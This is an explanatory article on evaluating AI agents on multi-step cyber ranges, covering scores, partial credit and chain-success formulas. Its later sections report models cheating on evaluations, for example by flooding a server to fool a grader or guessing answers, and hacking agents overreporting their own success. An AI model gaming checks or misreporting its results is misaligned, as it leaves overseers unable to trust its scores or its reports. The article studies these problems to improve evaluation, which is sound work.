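# Measuring long-horizon AI autonomy with multi-step task chains

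## How a multi-step cyber test works and what models have scored

In a multi-step cyber test, an AI system tries to carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network without human help. The attack is a chain of dependent steps. For example, a password from one machine may be the only way into the next, so a system that cannot complete one step cannot attempt the later ones. Governments and AI companies run these tests to track the danger of automated hacking. The results are also relevant to long-horizon autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long task.

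Many of the published results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Its test on a simulated network called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and no model finished all of them before April 2026. By December 2026, two models from the US company OpenAI had succeeded in every completed run on a much harder network.

### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

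The system under test is an agent, which is a language model that calls tools in a loop and uses the results to choose its next action. On a cyber test the main tool is usually a command line, so in one turn of the loop the model might type a command, read the output and decide what to type next. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts, the tools, some form of memory and the loop itself. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold, and the same model can do better or worse in another.

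Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text the agent may read and produce in one run, and therefore the cost. Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model processes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, prices a run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and run them privately.

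### Why evaluators moved from single tasks to chains

AISI has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, first by questioning them in chat and later with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. A CTF task is a self-contained security exercise that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Scoring is simple because the agent either produces the right flag or does not. By July 2026, AISI's suite had grown to 96 of these narrow tasks, covering skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The tasks have four levels of difficulty, ranging from one suited to people with a technical background but little security experience to one meant for specialists with at least ten years of experience.

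Models have moved up these difficulty levels quickly. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). By May, results on the longest tasks in the suite barely distinguished the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under that limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit.

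Harder CTF tasks could have removed the ceiling, but even expert-level CTF tasks test skills in isolation. AISI points out that real attacks string together dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. An agent might know every technique in the attack and still fail because it forgets a password it found much earlier or uses half its budget on a dead end.

Two comparisons suggest that, at least in some models, the ability to sustain a chain lags behind the separate skills. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. AISI treats the range results as the weaker evidence because it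 has dozens of narrow tasks and only a handful of ranges.

A failure partway through a chain is harder to diagnose than a failed CTF task. When GLM-5.2 stalled around the eleventh step, AISI could not tell from its trajectory alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the capacity to keep a long operation going.

### Ranges and milestones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. In AISI's first two ranges, security experts set up the machines, their services and the vulnerabilities in those services to form a sequential attack path from the point of entry to a final objective.

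The evaluator defines checkpoints, or milestones, along that path and scores them. The 32 "steps" of The Last Ones are milestones in this sense, and the agent may need many commands to get from one to the next. AISI's charts use "milestone" differently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, describes the 32 steps as grouped into nine "milestones", which the charts label M1 to M9. These nine are easier to think of as stages of the attack.

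Milestones allow partial credit for progress in a run that did not finish. End-to-end success requires a single run to complete the whole chain from the starting state with no human help.

### One run on The Last Ones

The Last Ones represents a small corporate network with about 20 hosts (computers and servers) on four subnets, which are separate segments of the network. The agent must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, an average of a little under 40 minutes per milestone.

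The agent starts inside the network. A real intruder would first have to break in, perhaps with a deceptive email or through a flaw in a public website, but the range leaves out this step. The agent has no login details at the start, according to the news site The Decoder. In the original evaluation, it used Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with many security-testing programs, along with some additional cyber tools. The scaffold was ReAct, a standard design in which the model alternates between reasoning in text and acting through a tool.

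The agent starts with reconnaissance, finding out which machines it can reach and what they are running. It then looks for a vulnerability and exploits it to gain control of a machine. From there it searches for credentials, such as passwords and keys, that other machines will accept, and uses them to move through the network, which security specialists call lateral movement. The agent can look around again from each new machine, so much of the work repeats with different obstacles. Some parts of the chain require reverse engineering. AISI calls the last of the nine stages full network takeover.

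A run may use up to 100 million tokens, forty times the 2.5 million that AISI allowed for a narrow task in its May comparison. That is far more text than a language model can take in at once, so the scaffold uses context compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a shorter version. Compaction may drop a detail that the agent needs several machines later.

AISI records the number of milestones reached in each run, from 0 to 32, and whether the agent finished. For most recent models, it makes ten runs and publishes how many finished and the average number of milestones across all runs, including those that stalled. Some older models had fewer full-length runs. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only five that continued to 100 million.

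### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which uses computers to operate physical equipment. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Cooling Tower remained unsolved for longer than The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, so the number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty.

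Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range in April 2026. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, which left its skill with industrial equipment largely untested. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. GPT-5.5 also did not complete the range when AISI first tested it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

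### The scores from April to August 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 milestones. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 and never finished.

AISI published its first results for GPT-5.5 at the end of April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and other accounts from those weeks give the score as 2 of 10, but AISI's May post gives it as 3 of 10. AISI explains there why Mythos Preview's scores changed, but not why GPT-5.5's did. According to The Decoder, the chart that accompanied the new results labels the OpenAI line "GPT-5.5-Cyber", which suggests that AISI tested a different version of the model, though it may equally have run the same version again. The difference is too small to mean much. A model with a 25% chance of finishing each run would score 2 of 10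 about 28% of the time and 3 of 10 about 25% of the time.

Mythos Preview's scores changed because Anthropic gave AISI access to a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed it. With ten runs each, luck could account for part of the rise on The Last Ones, though the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer checkpoint is more capable. AISI concluded that capability can jump notably without a new model release. A model's name alone therefore doesn't identify which version AISI tested.

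By the summer, several models had completed The Last Ones. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model that was about to become available for download. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July and updated in August, reports that Kimi K3 completed the range in 1 of 10 runs and averaged 17 milestones. GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Four publicly released closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) had by then completed the range, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 runs, but the assessment does not name them. It reports an average of 28.5 milestones for the most capable US models, which leaves little room on The Last Ones to measure further improvement.

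### Zero Energy and the latest results

AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority. It published the first results from the hardest of them, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its security controls are stronger than those of The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

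Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, working with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, solved it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, but the median was 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before.

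EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's missing twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem, so the missing run does not count against the model. An early configuration error also let the models reach internal resources that AISI had meant to keep off limits. Neither model obtained login credentials, which limits how much of the result the error could explain.

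The table lists the main scores in order of publication. Scores on different ranges are not comparable with one another.

| Published | Model | Range | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs finished; average 22 of 32 milestones | AISI |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | No run finished; average 16 of 32 | AISI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | No run finished | AISI |
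| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 runs finished | Axios |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs finished | AISI |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 runs finished | AISI |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs finished | AISI |
| July–August 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Average 11 of 32 milestones | UK AISI and CAISI |
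| July–August 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 runs finished; average 17 of 32 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| July–August 2026 | Most capable closed-weight models, unnamed | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 runs finished | UK AISI and CAISI |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No run finished | AISI |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs solved | Constantin |
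| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs solved | Constantin |

### Two ways to misread a score

A score of "6 of 10" on The Last Ones does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of taking over a company's network. The agent began with access to a small network that the designers had made vulnerable, and they had ensured that a complete path to the objective existed. No defenders were watching, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to them. The test could not show whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy removes the planted path and adds stronger protection, but it is also smaller than a typical corporate network and had no security team on duty.

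Testing conditions can widen the gap further. For the joint assessment and for Zero Energy, the evaluators switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping attackers. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but the score then overstates what an ordinary user could get from the public version. Cheating may also inflate scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that exploits a flaw in the test may get credit for an attack it did not perform.

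A low score can also understate what a model can do. Mythos Preview was still completing milestones as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. Scores also depend on the scaffold and on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. AISI made no special effort at elicitation in its tests of open-weight models, and said that it had probably underestimated them slightly as a result. Mythos Preview's April scores were out of date within weeks, when a newer checkpoint arrived under the same name.

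A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker, who needs only one run to work. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, earlier failures might alert the defenders and spoil later attempts, so the 83% figure applies only if nobody is monitoring the network.

A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a test the model could pass. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run, but it might fail on a slightly harder network, or it might solve any network AISI could currently build.

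## What step counts and partial credit measure

Mythos Preview finished three of its first ten runs on The Last Ones and averaged 22 of the 32 milestones, or 69%. This average combines runs that went very differently and gives trivial milestones the same weight as hard ones, so it doesn't measure the share of an attack that the model can carry out.

### The runs behind the average

Mythos Preview averaged 22 milestones over ten runs, or about 220 in total. The three runs that completed the attack account for 96 of them, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 17.7 each. AISI gives the average as a whole number, so the exact figure for those seven could be anywhere from 17.0 to 18.4. On average, they stalled a little past the halfway point. The overall average of 22 combines them with the finished runs and may not describe any single run.

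Opus 4.6 averaged 16 milestones and never finished. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs averaged only about 1.7 milestones more, and its three finished runs account for the other 4.3 milestones of the gap between the two models' averages. The main difference was that Mythos Preview sometimes finished, but someone who saw only the averages might conclude that it usually got much further.

Kimi K3 finished one of its ten runs and averaged 17 overall, more than Opus 4.6. Its nine unfinished runs averaged about 15.3, slightly less than Opus 4.6, but with so few runs, that difference could easily be chance.

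### Unequal milestones

A step count gives each of the 32 milestones about 3% of the total, however hard it is. The security company Irregular, which tests the hacking abilities of AI models, has tried to measure how much the steps of an attack differ in difficulty. Its *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system in which experts rate how hard each step is for a human, usually from 0 to 10. The worked example is a ten-step attack based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Using stolen credentials to reach a second computer is rated 3.4, while the next step, collecting data, is rated 0.8.

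The gap is larger than it looks because the scale is roughly exponential. To combine the ratings s₁ to sₙ of n steps, SOLVE+ uses this formula, then adds up to two points for the difficulty of planning the whole operation:

ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Inside the brackets, the step rated 3.4 contributes about 30 and the step rated 0.8 about 2.2, a ratio of more than 13 to 1. A step count would give each one-tenth of the credit. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the ratings are subjective and a step that is hard for people may be easy for a model. A step count overstates how much of the work an unfinished run has done if the easy milestones come first, and understates it if a hard obstacle comes early.

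Sets of separate tasks have the same problem. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that human solve times differ by a factor of 747 across the 40 tasks of Cybench, a widely used collection of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The average score on such a collection depends heavily on how many of its tasks are easy.

The evaluator also chooses how finely to divide the attack. AISI's 32 steps form nine stages. Scoring by steps gives a six-step stage twice the weight of a three-step stage, while scoring by stages gives them equal weight.

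An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose a chain has ten milestones and would take a skilled human 20 hours. The first six milestones take half an hour each, and the last four take 2, 3, 4 and 8 hours. Model A stops after the sixth milestone in all ten of its runs. Model B completes the chain in four of its ten runs but stops after the second milestone in the other six.

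| Measure | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average milestones, out of 10 | 6.0 (60%) | 5.2 (52%) | A |
| Average progress in human hours, out of 20 | 3.0 (15%) | 8.6 (43%) | B |
| Average milestones if the last one is split into four, out of 13 | 6.0 (46%) | 6.4 (49%) | B |
| Finished runs, out of 10 | 0 | 4 | B |

Model A leads on milestones, and model B leads by a wide margin on hours. Splitting the final milestone into four smaller ones puts model B ahead on milestones too, without any change in either model's runs. When each model makes a single run along the same path, both measures always rank the models the same way, because reaching more milestones also means covering more hours. The rankings differ here because model B's runs vary so much.

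Neither milestones nor hours measure harm. On The Last Ones, an agent that stalls at milestone 22 may control several machines and hold stolen passwords but not have the data it was meant to steal. Partial credit then overstates what the agent achieved by itself, although a human attacker might take over from that point. In Irregular's APT29 example, the attacker steals whatever is within reach early on, then decides whether the victim is worth more effort. An agent that failed halfway through that attack would get about half the credit after doing real damage, so its score would understate the harm.

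### How evaluators decide that a milestone counts

The simplest way to award credit is to have a program inspect the simulated network or the agent's answers. It might check whether a file is on a server, or whether the agent submitted a password that exists only on the target machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* lists The Last Ones among the tests scored by a program. A program is easy to rerun and applies the same standard to every agent. However, it doesn't check how the agent got a result, so it may give credit for work the agent skipped. It may also reject good work that takes an unexpected form.

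Audits of coding benchmarks have found both kinds of error. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix 500 real problems in open-source software and runs tests on the results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. The share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed.

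OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict and make agents look weaker than they are. Others cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers chose insufficient coverage most often as the fault, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found it in 4.1%.

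#### Milestones from written solutions

Many CTF challenges come with a write-up in which someone explains how they solved the challenge. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) turned such write-ups into lists of checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining control of an ordinary user account. An agent gets credit for reaching a checkpoint, whatever tools it uses.

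The study tested ten models on ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty, running each model three times on each challenge. The agent worked from a Kali Linux machine and attacked a second machine over a private network. It could take at most 60 actions and could search the web, but the researchers filtered out known solutions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. Four others scored between 20% and 22%, and the weakest scored 5%. Average scores on the individual challenges ranged from 10.1% to 24.6%. The researchers excluded expensive models, and their best performer is several versions older than GPT-5.5, so the scores are more useful for judging the method than for judging what AI can do now.

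A write-up may leave out a step or describe only one of several solutions. An agent that found another way in would then lose credit for real progress. Al-Kaswan and colleagues did not have this problem, because each of their challenges had a single solution path. In larger attacks, the order of steps is less fixed. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) uses eleven milestones, some of which an attacker can reach in parallel or at any stage, so two agents that each reached six might have done quite different things. A range like Zero Energy has no ready-made solution to take milestones from, because its designers planted no route.

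#### Language models as judges

A person or a program still has to compare the record of a run with the checkpoints. Al-Kaswan and colleagues first had four people label 60 records, with two people working independently on each. Labeling a record often took several hours at first and just under an hour later. The researchers then tried to automate the labeling by having one language model summarize the record and another judge the summary.

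Agreement here is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.78. The best combination of models, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash writing the summaries and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging them, reached 0.72 against the human labels. When xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance with all four judges, including Sonnet 4.6. A poor summary can omit or distort evidence before the judge sees it.

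A judge may also err mostly in one direction. For *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, people checked how language models had graded 128 runs. A judge that assessed the runs step by step was too lenient on 188 criteria and gave an average score of 0.83, while the human graders gave 0.70. A judge that assessed each run as a whole was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69, so its errors nearly cancelled out in the average.

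Errors of this size can change which model comes first. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on banking work and reports both partial credit and the share of attempts that meet every requirement. On tasks with several turns of conversation, Anthropic's Opus had the highest share of full passes under both language-model judges. On partial credit, Opus led under one judge, and Google's Gemini led under the other by 0.571 to 0.566. A lead that small means little, but the change in leader shows that a close ranking on partial credit may depend on the judge.

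Agents are unreliable judges of their own work. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three AI hacking systems on 20 tasks, each involving a publicly known vulnerability. The systems reported success in 132 of 360 runs, but when the researchers checked the records by hand, only 69 of those successes were valid. In the other 63, the system had guessed the answer, taken an invalid route or misread the evidence. An evaluator who trusted the reports would have recorded nearly twice the true success rate. The study used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and newer models may report their results more accurately.

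### Passing the tests without finishing the job

Even an accurate check may cover only part of the job. *Research Update*, published in 2025 by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, compares automatic tests with human review. METR gave 18 real issues from two large open-source software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The people who maintain the projects had taken an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. The agent's solutions passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

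METR staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions, only four of which had passed the tests, and found none good enough for the project to accept as it stood. Of the four that had passed, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time that the original work had taken.

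A larger follow-up supports the finding but suggests a smaller gap. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They approved 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were, METR found that they would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. The agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback, which may partly explain their low approval rate.

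These results apply only partly to cyber ranges. An attacker can steal data with messy, poorly documented code, but may also need to stay hidden or keep access for weeks. A check that looks only for the stolen data would not measure stealth or continued access.

### Credit by unintended routes

Sometimes an agent gets credit without showing the skill the test is meant to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI used an AI tool to help search records of its past evaluations for such cases. They distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the scoring.

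On Cybench, agents found answers or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of the recorded runs. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software vulnerabilities, 4.8% of runs succeeded by crashing the target server in an unintended way. One task required a request designed to trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted the result. Both figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases.

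CAISI found that several models exploited the same loopholes in a few of the CVE-Bench tasks. In a chain, one milestone with such a loophole could raise the score of every model that reached it. Loopholes can also distort comparisons because, as CAISI notes in its *Background*, they put models that keep to the purpose of the task at a disadvantage.

Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench records tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded. In AISI's more recent tests, every model tried to cheat in some runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff read the records by hand before the institute publishes a capability score. To AISI's knowledge, no cheating has inflated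 its published results. Some cheating may have gone undetected, but the frequency of attempts is a poor guide to how inaccurate the published scores are.

An unplanned route isn't always cheating. Using a published walkthrough is, because no real target comes with one, but a real attacker would use a vulnerability that a range's designers had left in by accident. Milestones make such vulnerabilities harder to score. If an agent uses one to jump from milestone 9 to milestone 15, giving it credit for the five milestones in between would overstate the skills it has shown, but withholding that credit would understate how close it is to the objective.

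### The case for partial credit

Partial credit is most useful when full success is rare or absent. When no model could yet finish The Last Ones, step counts showed that newer models were getting further, which gave governments and companies some warning before the first complete attack. In preliminary tests by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, no agent fully solved any of the ten challenges, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no difference between the models.

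The problem extends beyond hacking. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 920,000 results from 30 benchmarks and recalculated scores under different rules. It found that when a task counts as a success only if every check passes, the success rate can be close to zero even though agents pass many of the individual checks. HarveyAI-Lab, one of the benchmarks, averages about 60 checks per task and requires an agent to pass all of them.

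Milestones can also show where agents get stuck, which a failure rate alone cannot. Yu and colleagues found that failures were concentrated at two points, confirming which part of the target was vulnerable and getting the exploit to work. Developers can use this to see what to improve, and defenders can see which stages of an attack AI systems still have trouble with.

Much of this information is lost when an evaluator publishes only an average. For a range with ten runs, a list of stopping points would fit on one line and show how many runs finished, where the others stalled and whether they all met the same obstacle.

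## From the success of each step to the success of the whole chain

To finish a range, an agent has to pass every milestone in one run, so even a small chance of failure at each milestone can make finishing unlikely. The simplest calculation assumes that all milestones are equally hard and that every failure is final. Neither assumption is quite true, so the calculation can overstate or understate an agent's chance of finishing.

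### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a chain has n steps, that an agent passes each step with the same probability p, and that one failure ends the run. The agent passes the first two steps with probability p × p, and all n steps with probability:

p^n

To find how long a chain the agent can finish with some chosen probability s, set p^n equal to s and solve for n:

n = ln s / ln p

The table applies both formulas.

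| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Longest chain with at least a 50% chance | Longest chain with at least an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 6 steps | 2 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18 steps | 5 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 692 steps | 223 steps |

Small gains in p lengthen the chain so much because its length is roughly inversely proportional to the agent's failure rate at each step. Going from 98% to 99% halves the failure rate and so doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, which makes the chain ten times as long.

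Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. In one experiment, models had to look up a series of numbers and give the total in a single answer. Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 could handle 2,176. By the formula, those lengths correspond to success rates of about 99.95% and 99.99% per step. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that a test of single steps could miss a fivefold difference in length.

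### The formula and The Last Ones

The formula also predicts the average number of milestones. An agent reaches milestone k with probability p^k, so its average over many runs is:

p + p^2 + … + p^n = p(1 − p^n) / (1 − p)

An evaluator can therefore calculate p from a published average and check whether the agent finished as often as that p implies. AISI's average of 22 milestones for Mythos Preview implies a p of about 0.976 and a 46% chance of finishing, but only 30% of the runs finished. A 30% chance of finishing would imply a p of about 0.963 and an average of only about 18 milestones.

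| Model | Average milestones, out of 32 | Implied p | Implied chance of finishing | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 0.976 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0.958 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 22% | 0 of 10 |

All three models finished less often than the formula predicts from their average number of milestones, but ten runs are too few to reject the formula for any of them. An agent with a 46% chance of finishing would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time. For Mythos Preview, a compromise per-step success rate of 0.969 predicts an average of 20 milestones and a 37% chance of finishing, and luck could easily explain the differences between these predictions and the results.

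### Unequal milestones

If the shortfall is real, the most likely cause is that some milestones are much harder than others. Suppose an agent passes 31 of the 32 milestones with 99% probability each and the other one with 41% probability. It will finish 30% of its runs wherever the hard milestone is, but its average depends heavily on that milestone's position.

| Position of the hard milestone | Average milestones | Chance of finishing implied by the average | True chance of finishing |
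|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 | 8% | 30% |
| 21st | 22 | 46% | 30% |
| 32nd | 27 | 70% | 30% |

With the hard milestone in 21st place, this invented chain reproduces both of Mythos Preview's results. Many other combinations would too, so the match does not show where any obstacle lies in the real range. But the example does show that predicting completion from an average gives too high a figure when the main obstacle comes late and too low a figure when it comes early.

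Averaging the success rates of separate steps is risky for the same reason. An agent that always passes 31 steps and never passes the 32nd has an average success rate of 97% per step. The formula would give it a 36% chance of finishing, but its real chance is zero.

### Accuracy that falls during a run

Even when every step is equally hard, an agent may get worse as it goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

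The models in this experiment answered without first reasoning in text. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the experiment, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, more than half of its runs would have had no mistakes through turn 68.

The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to find out why accuracy fell. When they made all the earlier answers correct, most models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the record alone lowers accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this decline. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record, accuracy fell further, even in those large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model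 becomes more likely to make mistakes when the record contains its own earlier ones.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The best current agents also reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem on cyber ranges than the 2025 results suggest.

Longer tasks may also bring new kinds of failure. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. They lengthened the tasks by adding steps that even a perfect agent would need, so repeating a failed action did not make a task count as longer. As tasks grew, planning errors and forgotten instructions made up a larger share of the failures. A success rate measured on short tasks would leave out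 many of these failures and overstate performance on long ones.

### Good runs, bad runs and recovery

Steps in the same run also tend to succeed or fail together. An agent that understands the network early may do well throughout, while one that starts with a wrong idea may struggle at every milestone. Suppose half of an agent's runs are good ones, with a 99% chance of passing each milestone, and half are bad ones, with a 91% chance. The agent passes the first milestone 95% of the time, which the formula converts to a 19% chance of finishing all 32, but it actually finishes 39% of its runs. Bad runs tend to end early, so the runs that reach the last milestone pass it about 98.5% of the time. When failures cluster in particular runs, extrapolating from the success rate on early steps underestimates the chance of finishing.

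Recovery also improves the chance of finishing, because an agent can fail a command and still pass the milestone. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a milestone on each attempt and can try five times, it has about a 97% chance of passing that milestone and a 36% chance of passing 32 in a row. With three attempts per milestone, the chance of passing all 32 is about 1%, and with ten it is 97%.

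Those figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. But an agent that has misunderstood the network may repeat the same mistake. If such a misunderstanding causes every attempt to fail at 5% of milestones, the chance of finishing the chain cannot exceed 19%, however many attempts the agent makes.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how such errors persist by having Claude read the records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy, so going back to an earlier point would have led the agent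 to repeat the mistake.

The study provides little evidence about how often agents recover, because its sample could not include runs in which the agent recovered and then succeeded. It also covers older systems. But it suggests that when agents fail, their repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, so treating the attempts as independent would overstate the benefit of trying again.

### A half-life for AI agents

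Counting steps works within one range, but not for comparing tasks that different people have divided differently. The alternative is to measure a task's length by the time a skilled human would need. The hazard rate then replaces the failure rate per step. It is the chance that the agent fails fatally in the next minute or hour of task length, given that it hasn't already done so.

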